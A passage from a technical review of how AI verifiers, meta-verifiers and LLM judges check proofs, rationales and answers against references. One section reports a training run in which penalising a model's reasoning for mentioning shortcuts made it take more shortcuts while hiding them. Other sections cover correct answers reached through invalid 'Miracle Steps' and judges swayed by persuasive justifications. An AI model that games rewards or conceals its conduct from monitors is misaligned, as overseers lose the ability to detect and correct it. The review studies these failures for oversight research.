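| Accepting only if eight runs all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

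Rewarding the reasons raised the balanced score by 2.6 points, though with 94 proofs some of that gain could be chance. Adding valid proofs to the training data raised the score far more. A plausible explanation for the difference from DeepSeekMath-V2 is that this meta-verifier also checks whether the critique found the errors that the experts found. A verifier can satisfy DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier by reporting only errors it has high confidence in.

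For some tasks, a formula can replace the meta-verifier, so no model has to judge an explanation. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train verifiers that decide whether an image matches a written request. If the verifier answers no, it also draws a box around the fault. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so a box in the wrong place gets little or no reward.

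The paper compared boxes with written explanations, which a small language model checked against the correct ones. On a benchmark of image checks, one verifier scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. These results are a tie, although the paper's summary describes boxes as better. Boxes were faster to train with, as computing the reward took 0.02 milliseconds instead of 20 and each training step was about a fifth shorter. Using a formula also means that persuasive wording can't earn a bad explanation a reward, but the method needs images whose faults people have already marked.

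The second experiment in *OmniVerifier-M1* is about the multiplication itself. If the reward for the box counts only when the verdict is right, a verifier that wrongly approves a faulty image learns nothing about where the fault was. Let *p* be the probability of a correct verdict. The average training signal for the box shrinks by a factor of *p*, and its variance becomes

*p* · Var + *p*(1 − *p*) · ‖mean‖²

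where Var and the mean describe the signal when the box has a reward of its own. The second term is extra noise from the verdict's being right on some attempts and wrong on others. With *p* = 0.6, the signal is 40% weaker, and weaker relative to its noise as well.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the two skills on separate examples. This raised the scores from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680, compared with 0.650 and 0.654 before any of this training. The gains are small, and a correct verdict now gets its full reward whatever the reasons given for it, which is the loophole the product was meant to close. The product in DeepSeekMath-V2 also loses less of the signal, because half of it remains when a score is off by 0.5.

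### Turning confirmed critiques into labels

In training, the meta-verifier only shapes the verifier's habits. DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses it for a true validity check on individual critiques. As the model that writes proofs improves, its errors become harder to spot, and experts need longer to score each proof. Shao and colleagues replace them with the following procedure:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof, each with a score.
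2. For every critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* separate assessments. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique has a valid complaint, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data set.

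Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Three critiques give the proof about *n*² + *n* a score of 0, and the other five find nothing wrong. Two of the three point out that the proof covers only three cases, and each gets five confirmations out of five. The third makes the false complaint about the algebra and gets one confirmation. Two valid critiques are enough, so the proof is labelled 0. A majority vote among the eight critiques would have labelled it 1.

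Requiring *k* valid critiques protects sound proofs from occasional mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each critique of a sound proof has a 20% chance of inventing a fault, and that the assessors wrongly confirm 6% of invented faults. With eight critiques, about 9% of sound proofs would have at least one confirmed fault, but only about 0.4% would have at least two. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, but a sound step that looks wrong could draw the same false complaint from several critiques.

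This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

### What a majority vote assumes

Voting among assessors works well if they err independently. If five assessors are each right 80% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

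If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and four of the assessments are wasted.

Real cases fall somewhere in between, and fairly mild assumptions can remove most of the gain from voting. Suppose that four critiques in five are easy to assess, and each assessor is right about them 95% of the time. The fifth contains a convincing false complaint, which each assessor detects only 20% of the time. Each assessor's average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of five would now be right only about 81% of the time. Voting adds little on the easy cases, where assessors were already nearly always right, and it would lower the detection rate for convincing false complaints from 20% to 6%.

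Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence nine language models from seven families really have. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the majority view of 100 people. If *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of *N* models is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*φ*)

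independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and five would be worth about two. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, where independent voters with the same abilities would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Judging proofs may also be different. However, the *m* assessments in DeepSeekMath-V2 appear to come from a single model, so they would probably differ even less than assessments from nine models made by different companies.

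Repeated sampling from one model still removes careless mistakes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had one model check every step of a set of mathematical solutions. They then marked 788 of the steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The label from a single check matched theirs on 76% of the steps, and the majority label from 16 checks matched on 89%.

### Whether confirming a fault is easier than finding one

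Meta-verification rests on the claim that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch. Shao and colleagues state this without testing it separately. It is plausible for the proof about *n*² + *n*, where multiplying out the bracket is enough to show that the complaint is false.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, which is something a verifier can use to test the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a given verifier can confirm it within a fixed limit on effort. By this definition, a critique that identifies a real fault is still invalid if the effort needed to confirm it exceeds that limit.

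In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of models from two families reviewed possible errors in medical notes written by AI. It confirmed 32.2% of the reported errors in doses and other measured values, and 24.6% of the reported fabrications, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. A dose can be checked against the transcript of the visit, but judging an omission requires deciding what the note should contain. These percentages don't show how many reports were true. The omission figure may be low because the panel rejected real omissions, or because the models that searched for omissions raised more false alarms.

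*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on two tasks in research-level mathematics. The first was to judge whole solutions, and the second was to judge whether a particular reported error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single errors, where 0.5 is guessing. That gap is large, but the model was ranking different things in the two tasks. If many of the reported errors were obviously spurious, the second task would be easy for that reason alone.

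Nie and colleagues built a verifier around this difference. One part splits a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for errors in each. Another classifies each reported error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects a solution if the share of "substantial" judgements for any one error passes a threshold. The researchers compared this system with 16 votes on the whole solution, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions.

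| Flawed solutions rejected | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Votes on reported errors | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, after training the second part | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The thresholds were chosen on the test problems, so a mathematician who had to set one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Outside benchmarks, the method used stronger models and found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed them, and the main results still held after the mistakes were corrected.

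The "minor" category matters because many unfounded complaints exaggerate the importance of real details. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected valid proofs 95 times, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated customary omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious faults.

An experiment with people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also supports the claim. Participants were given questions from Chinese school and civil service exams. On the mathematics questions, those who answered directly were right 66.3% of the time. Those who first compared two other people's answers reached 82.5%, and those who also saw two such comparisons reached 90.6%. Part of the gain comes from pooling several people's work, since a majority vote over five direct answers scored 81.8%.

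The language models tested mostly didn't improve in this way. When both critiques they received were wrong, Gemma2 9B found the right answer 4.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.6%. These are small, old models, and answering a question is a different task from rating a critique. Still, the result is a reason to train a meta-verifier rather than just prompt one.

### How often meta-verifiers err

Wang and colleagues asked three untrained models whether critiques of everyday answers were correct. They then had the models compare the main points of the model-written critique with those of a critique that a person had written for the same pair.

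| Meta-verifier | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The test used only 49 critiques, so each figure could easily be off by ten points, but the pattern is clear enough. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than chance, which could happen if most of the critiques were flawed and it approved nearly all of them. Given the gap between the columns, we can also infer little from the 96.7% agreement in Kong and colleagues' work about DeepSeekMath-V2, whose meta-verifier has no expert analysis to consult. Shao and colleagues trained that meta-verifier on expert ratings, which should help, but they don't report its error rate.

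A human analysis can also cause false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs with human ones and flagged 29 errors. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the AI's proof left out a case that appeared in a longer proof by Heath, and the judge wrongly treated the omission as an error.

### Faults that no critique reports

A meta-verifier that reviews reported faults can't find the ones missing from the critique. Under the instructions in DeepSeekMath-V2, if a critique reports no faults, the meta-verifier must accept that part of it "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

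During training, the experts' scores catch such omissions. The labelling procedure has no expert score, so it relies on the number of critiques. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, eight critiques will all miss it 43% of the time, and the flawed proof will be labelled 1. With 64 critiques, the chance falls to about 0.1%. For its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 generates 64 critiques of each proof and stops searching when a proof passes all of them. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, more critiques will not help, and the next version of the verifier would learn from the wrong label that such proofs are correct.

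The same limit appears in Nie and colleagues' results table. On Hard2Verify, training the part that judges reported errors brought no improvement, because it was already confirming nearly every real error it received. The remaining flawed solutions got through because the part that reports errors had not reported theirs.

*ScalePRM* has a model check each step of a solution and then criticise its own check, looking for missed mistakes as well as steps it wrongly flagged. The model merges the check and the criticism into a revised check. Rahman and colleagues trained new verifiers on the revised checks and tested how well they found the first wrong step in a solution. The score rose from 63.9 to 65.8 for a verifier that only labels steps, and from 59.8 to 62.1 for one that also explains its labels. Training on the majority view of 16 independent checks did better, at 67.5 and 65.7, but took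 far more computation than the three passes of checking, criticising and merging.

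## Checking the reasons given for an answer

The model that wrote an answer usually also wrote the rationale for it, and a policy earns more reward if its reasons convince the verifier. Sperber and colleagues' point about speakers who have their own interests therefore applies better to rationales than to rubrics.

A rationale can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. A verifier that checks only final answers would reward the 16/64 solution as much as one that used a sound method.

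### Choosing sound rationales to train on

Before they built C2, Kawabata and Sugawara tried to teach verifiers to distinguish correct answers with valid reasons from those without. Developers usually trained a verifier by labelling every solution with the right final answer as good. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) checked how often such solutions had valid reasons. On yes/no questions that require several facts, Llama-2 7B, a small open model, answered 59% correctly, but only 19% of those correct answers had a valid rationale. Guessing would get half of the questions right, so many of the correct answers were probably luck. GPT-4 judged the rationales, given the relevant facts, and its labels agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own.

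They then replaced ordinary training examples, a tenth at a time, with examples whose reasons GPT-4 had approved. The verifier got steadily better at finding the solution with valid reasons, but its ability to pick a right answer barely changed, so a developer who measured only the answers would have missed the improvement.

GPT-4's approval depended on facts that human annotators had supplied, so Kawabata and Sugawara looked for a method that needs no extra human labels. The model writes many solutions, and the system keeps some that reach the right answer. The same model then compares their rationales in pairs, judging each pair several times and in both orders. The majority choice advances to the next round, and the tournament's winner becomes a positive training example for the verifier.

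In the test, each verifier chose from five solutions: one with a right answer and valid reasons, two with a right answer and flawed reasons, and two with a wrong answer. The table shows how often each verifier picked the valid solution. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Positive training examples | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Reading questions (DROP) | Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) |
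|---|---|---|---|
| Any solution with the right answer | 38.9% | 36.0% | 30.1% |
| Tournament winners | 53.1% | 40.9% | 39.0% |

The verifiers still missed the valid solution about half the time or more. One reason may be that a tournament has a winner even if every rationale in it is flawed. If each correct answer independently had a 19% chance of a valid rationale, nearly one in five tournaments with eight candidates would have no valid rationale. Kawabata and Sugawara also found that repeated comparisons can amplify the model's preference for longer rationales.

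### Recognising a wrong reason behind a right answer

Current models write far better rationales than Llama-2 did, but they don't always recognise bad ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to write answers with particular kinds of reasons, then asked each model whether its own response fitted the description. In one test, the model had to answer correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation was wrong. The prompt gave the example that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five.

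| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed that it had |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% |

Each question had a yes/no answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models correctly marked a bad reason as wrong more often when the answer was also wrong, which suggests a right answer can make a bad reason look better. They did worst with incomplete reasons, which lack a step needed to justify the answer.

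These figures measure how often each model agreed with itself, and nobody independently checked the explanations. On right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-5 agreed with itself only 47% of the time and GPT-4o 100% of the time. GPT-5 may have failed to recognise its wrong explanations, or it may have written sound ones by mistake and then judged them correctly. The expected reply was always yes, so a model that tends to say yes would score well even if it could not judge the explanations.

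High agreement isn't a sign of reliability either. In a medical comparison by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models with higher self-agreement also repeated more of the clinical mistakes on a doctor-validated list, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. But this pattern appeared only in comparisons between models, of which there were about ten. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

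### Whether a justification helps anyone catch an error

A verifier doesn't need a perfect rationale, only one that makes errors easier to see. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. A rater, which can be a person or a model, first says whether an answer is correct without seeing any justification. A rater then judges the answer with the justification. The first verdict sorts the answers into four groups:

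- FP: wrong answers that the rater accepted
- TN: wrong answers that the rater rejected
- FN: right answers that the rater rejected
- TP: right answers that the rater accepted

Let *v* be the share of correct verdicts in a group once the rater sees the justification. The measure is the plain average of the four shares:

*v*(bal) = [*v*(FP) + *v*(TN) + *v*(FN) + *v*(TP)] / 4

Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and the rater accepts every justified answer. The rater's overall accuracy is 90%, but *v*(bal) is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as for random verdicts. Because the four terms have equal weight, a rater can't score well just by trusting a model that is usually right.

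Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters. The results below compare a weak model's justifications with a much stronger model's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 56.3% | 83.3% |
| *v*(FP) | 47.9% | 5.2% |
| *v*(TN) | 84.4% | 27.5% |
| *v*(FN) | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| *v*(TP) | 89.0% | 99.5% |
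| *v*(bal) | 0.654 | 0.563 |

With DeepSeek-V3's justifications, the raters accepted nearly every answer. Of the wrong answers they had rejected unaided, they now rejected only about a quarter. The justifications seem to have persuaded them, though part of the drop may come from the test's design, because the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified one immediately. DeepSeek-V3's remaining errors are also probably on harder questions, where any rater would struggle.

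Zhu and colleagues describe the same trend on all five of their benchmarks, but their results include an exception, which shows that a strong model's justifications can be easy to check. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama4-Maverick answered 90.3% of questions correctly and had the highest *v*(bal) of the seven models, at 0.833.

Preference training may make errors harder to spot. For Tulu3.1-8B's justifications on school arithmetic problems, *v*(FP) fell from 71.7% to 60.2% after DPO, while the model's own accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The training may also have removed the easier errors, leaving the harder ones.

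They also tested 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics questions. Each student judged eight bare answers and eight justified ones, all to different questions. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which doesn't show that justifications did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

Justifications helped the model raters much more. When the raters had to answer immediately, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The 55.0% is unusually low because the researchers chose the questions so that about half of the immediate verdicts on answers without justifications would be wrong. When the raters could reason first, the gain was smaller, from 85.0% to 90.8%. A justification seems to be most useful to a rater that hasn't worked through the problem itself.

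### Gaps that judges fill in

Incomplete reasons are hard to catch partly because a judge can supply the missing step without noticing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give a clear example. Their problems list rules and facts, and a model has to prove a conclusion from them, citing what it uses at every step. One rule had this form:

Operational and Dispensers → Controlled

The model QwQ-32B cited the two conditions and concluded "Controlled" without citing the rule. The conditions don't imply that conclusion without the rule, so the step was invalid as written. A formal logic solver rejected it, but the language models that judged the proof accepted it.

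The missing rule was in the problem, so the conclusion was true and the proof was easy to repair. A teacher might reasonably let it pass. But a judge that fills in missing rules may supply a plausible one that doesn't exist. Judges can also be too strict. One rejected a valid step because it combined several inferences.

Wu and colleagues gave three judges a reference to work from and compared their verdicts with human labels for every step. The judges agreed with the labels on 77% to 87% of steps. In a second method, a language model translated each step into formal logic and a solver checked it. This method agreed with the labels on 97.6% or 98.8% of steps, depending on the translating model. The method works so well partly because each problem comes with a complete list of permitted premises, which medical and historical arguments lack.

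Some gaps are much larger than one uncited rule. Mang and colleagues use the term "Miracle Steps" for solutions that suddenly state the correct result after confused or invalid work. They found these in a four-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were right. To see where the answers came from, they had the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely guesses. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model may have memorised some of these answers.

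Stronger models made the same kinds of error less often. Mang and colleagues gave four such models 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, and newer models may well do better.

A rubric can help a verifier find such leaps. Mang and colleagues trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against rubrics that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. The criteria included whether each step follows from the last and whether the solution proves a general claim or only tests a few cases. The researchers treated any solution that scored below 10 as flawed. They measured detection by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms.

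| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Model that scores each step | 0.381 |
| Prompted model with a list of common flaws | 0.549 |
| Trained model with a rubric for the problem | 0.693 |

The comparison favours the rubrics, because the detector that used them was also trained on Gemini's scores and the prompted model was not. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the training. Even among solutions with full marks, 17.6% had flawed reasoning.

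### Checking each claim against outside evidence

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges believed reasoning that the visible record contradicted, and that warnings only partly helped. A more promising remedy is to break a rationale into separate claims and check each against evidence that the rationale's author doesn't control, such as the user's request, a source document, the result of running a program or the output of a logic solver.

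Suppose the verifier receives this rationale for answer B, the nine-sentence summary of the swimming-pool article: "B explains the pool's history, which A leaves out. A also omits the repair costs. The user wanted enough background for a newcomer, so B is better." The check would go as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B explains the history and A doesn't | Both answers and the article | True |
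| A omits the repair costs | Answer A and the article | True |
| The user wanted background for a newcomer | The request | Unsupported |
| Therefore B is better | The request and the surviving claims | Does not follow |

Two of the three factual claims are true, so a verifier that only counted true claims might accept the rationale. The last row matters most because the rationale never mentions that the request asks for two sentences, and leaving out the history and the costs is a reasonable way to meet that limit. The verifier therefore has to check the inference as well as the facts, and read the request for itself, because the rationale's author chose which facts to include.

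Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this remedy on factual questions. One model extracted the claims from a justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then rewrote the justification with notes beside the doubtful claims. This raised *v*(bal) by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models on both question sets. Rewriting the justifications more clearly had no consistent effect, and neither did making the less confident ones sound uncertain.

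The gain may not come entirely from checking the reasons. Claude saw the question and the whole response, so it could work out the answer itself. One of the extracted claims might also state the response's answer, and if Claude marks that claim as incorrect in a note, the rater learns the verdict from the note. A stricter test would hide the final answer from the fact-checker.

For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the justification with other solutions to the same problem and had a model point out where they disagreed. This raised *v*(bal) by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics problems. The effect on factual questions was mixed, and in one case *v*(bal) fell by 0.069. Other solutions from the same model are weaker evidence than a source document because they can all repeat the same mistake.

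### When the check becomes a reward

Scores from checking a model's reasons can also be used as the reward in training. Mang and colleagues compared training on their rubric-based scores with training on final answers alone. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Cases where the model applied an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed working.

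They also gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from a difficult maths competition. The share of problems with at least one fully sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which solutions were sound, and it had also produced the rubrics and scores used for the reward. Human checks found that its judgements were fairly accurate and didn't favour the rubric-trained model, but that model could still have learned to avoid only the flaws that Gemini detects.

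In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often it took shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

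Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the effect might be weaker in other models. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

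The accident also raises the possibility that Miracle Steps dropped because the model had learned to write plausible steps leading up to an answer it still recalled. Mang and colleagues could check for this by repeating their no-working test on the rubric-trained model's solutions. This may not matter much in mathematics, because a proof with valid steps is valid however the model found it. It matters more when the rationale describes the model's own conduct, such as whether it took a shortcut. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because they left signs in the solutions that the penalty on the reasoning had not taught the model to hide.

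## When the supplied material contradicts the judge's own knowledge

A verifier often has no source document or program output to check a claim against, only its own knowledge. When the supplied material conflicts with that knowledge, the verifier has to choose which to rely on. Researchers disagree about the right choice. C2's prompt tells the verifier to be vigilant and set aside a rubric that seems wrong, and Kawabata and Sugawara count this as a success when the rubric really is misleading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) count much the same behaviour as a failure. Their judges received a reference answer that conflicted with their own knowledge, and graded by that knowledge instead.

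### Judges that overrule the answer key

Lee and colleagues took factual questions from four public collections and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For the question of who won the best-goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference answer was Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced it with another answer of the same type from the same collection, Joyce John II. A plausible swap used a believable mistake generated by GPT-5, in this case another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swapped references that the judges considered wrong.

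They also generated two answers to each question, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one. This gives four pairings:

| Reference | Answer | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |

The expected verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference, not on whether the answer is true. For most judges, accuracy fell most with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns of the table below split the results for swapped references according to which answer the judge graded.

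| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Original answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

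(For the larger Qwen model with reasoning, the two published breakdown figures average 84.5%, slightly below the published total.)

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, although the task only required checking whether the two agreed. It usually rejected the original answer under the swapped reference too.

The judges seem to understand the task. The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues used references that were wrong according to the dataset but matched the judge's own answer. The loss was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. The judges therefore overrode the reference most where their own knowledge was probably strongest, which is reasonable when a reference is in doubt.

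Judges already defer to the reference most on questions about changing facts. This result also weakens one practical argument for strict adherence, which is that a reference may be newer than the judge's training data, in which case the judge should defer to it.

Instructions helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade by the reference alone and not to use outside knowledge, its loss on SciQ with random swaps fell from 48.7 points to 34.1.

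*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar test with rubrics. A model reversed the meaning of one criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and a judge graded the same response under both versions. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right, because a response that never mentions rest fails both a criterion that requires recommending rest and one that requires advising against it. The judge may also have barely noticed the change, so this test can't distinguish a judge that rejected the reversed criterion from one that wasn't paying attention to it.

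### Whether more capable judges adhere better

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, and their results support this for model size when models answer without reasoning first. On SciQ with randomly swapped references, accuracy was 57.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 45.7% for the 32B version and 35.1% for the 72B version. A larger model has probably learned more science, so a swapped reference is less able to override what it has learned.

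The conclusion doesn't hold for capability in general. Reasoning raised Qwen-3-30B from 49.3% to 85.2%, and GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, lost only 2.3 points. Among the models that reason, the 30B version scored 27 points higher than the 4B version, so size helps too. A developer who uses a recent reasoning model as a judge should expect far less of this problem than GPT-4o's results suggest.

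Qwen-3-4B shows how a small change in average accuracy can hide a large change in behaviour. Reasoning raised its accuracy by less than four points. Without reasoning, it rejected most answers of both kinds. With reasoning, it accepted 93% of the matching answers but also 76% of the original ones, as if support from either the reference or its own knowledge were enough. Used as a reward model with reasoning, it would reward two incompatible answers to the same question.

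Prompting a model to reason is a poor substitute for training it to reason. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its grades step by step, the model's loss on SciQ with random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. They read 50 explanations from random-swap cases in which this prompt had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge overrode the reference with its own knowledge. In one, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the mistake, and that the enemy should be Shere Khan. On PopQA, however, which consists largely of "who" questions, the same prompt reduced the loss from 27.1 points to 15.7.

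### References that define the task and references that are evidence

The judge was right about Shere Khan and was marked wrong only because Lee and colleagues define a correct verdict as one that agrees with the reference, so the reference can't be wrong in their test. In C2, the correct verdict is a recorded preference that exists independently of the rubric, so the rubric is only evidence about that preference and can be wrong.

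A judge should follow the supplied material when it defines the task. If an examiner marks some candidates by the official key and others by personal opinion, nobody can compare the marks. A company's refund policy also defines the task, as does a dataset that deliberately asks about an imaginary world. In the swimming-pool case, the user's two-sentence limit defines the task, so the judge's knowledge that longer summaries are more informative is no reason to override it.

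Checking the material makes more sense when it tries to describe a standard that exists independently of it. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote C2's rubrics, and nearly half of those from the trained generator had at least one fault. Even a human-written reference can cover too little. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference assumed a narrower meaning, such as who played the girl in the 2003 film, while the answer explained that the boy and girl have no names. The judge ignored the reference and marked the answer correct, which is defensible because the question is so vague.

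A judge can also follow a reference too closely when the reference is true. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries and in short answers to questions, and varied what it was given besides the text under review. The table shows its balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is what guessing would score.

| Material shown | News summaries | Answers to questions |
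|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. The judge flagged 70% of sound sentences, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the reference as a complete record, although it was one of many acceptable summaries. If the reference for the swimming-pool article mentions the repair costs and the answer mentions the date of the vote, such a judge would flag the date as unsupported, even though it is in the article.

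Each question in the other test had one correct answer, so the reference was enough to decide whether an answer was right. Part of the improvement on that test is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%). The result on summaries comes from one judge and one collection of articles, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

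A reference is most valuable when the judge doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges do badly on questions they can't answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, agreed with human graders more closely when given better references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. A judge that overrode every reference it disagreed with would lose this benefit.

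The two views also lead to opposite kinds of training. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on conflicts where grading correctly means setting aside their own beliefs. C2 rewards a verifier for recognising that a rubric is misleading. A developer who trained one model both ways would have to make clear in the prompt whether the supplied material defines the task or is only evidence.

### When the check is only agreement with oneself

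If a verifier accepts a rubric only when the rubric favours the answer the verifier already prefers, the rubric can never correct a mistake. The verifier returns its preferred answer whether it accepts the rubric or rejects it and judges again unaided. The system is exactly as accurate as it would be without rubrics, but uses more than twice the compute.

Under C2's prompt, the verifier compares the rubric with its own idea of the ideal answer. If that idea is wrong, a sound rubric will look misleading.

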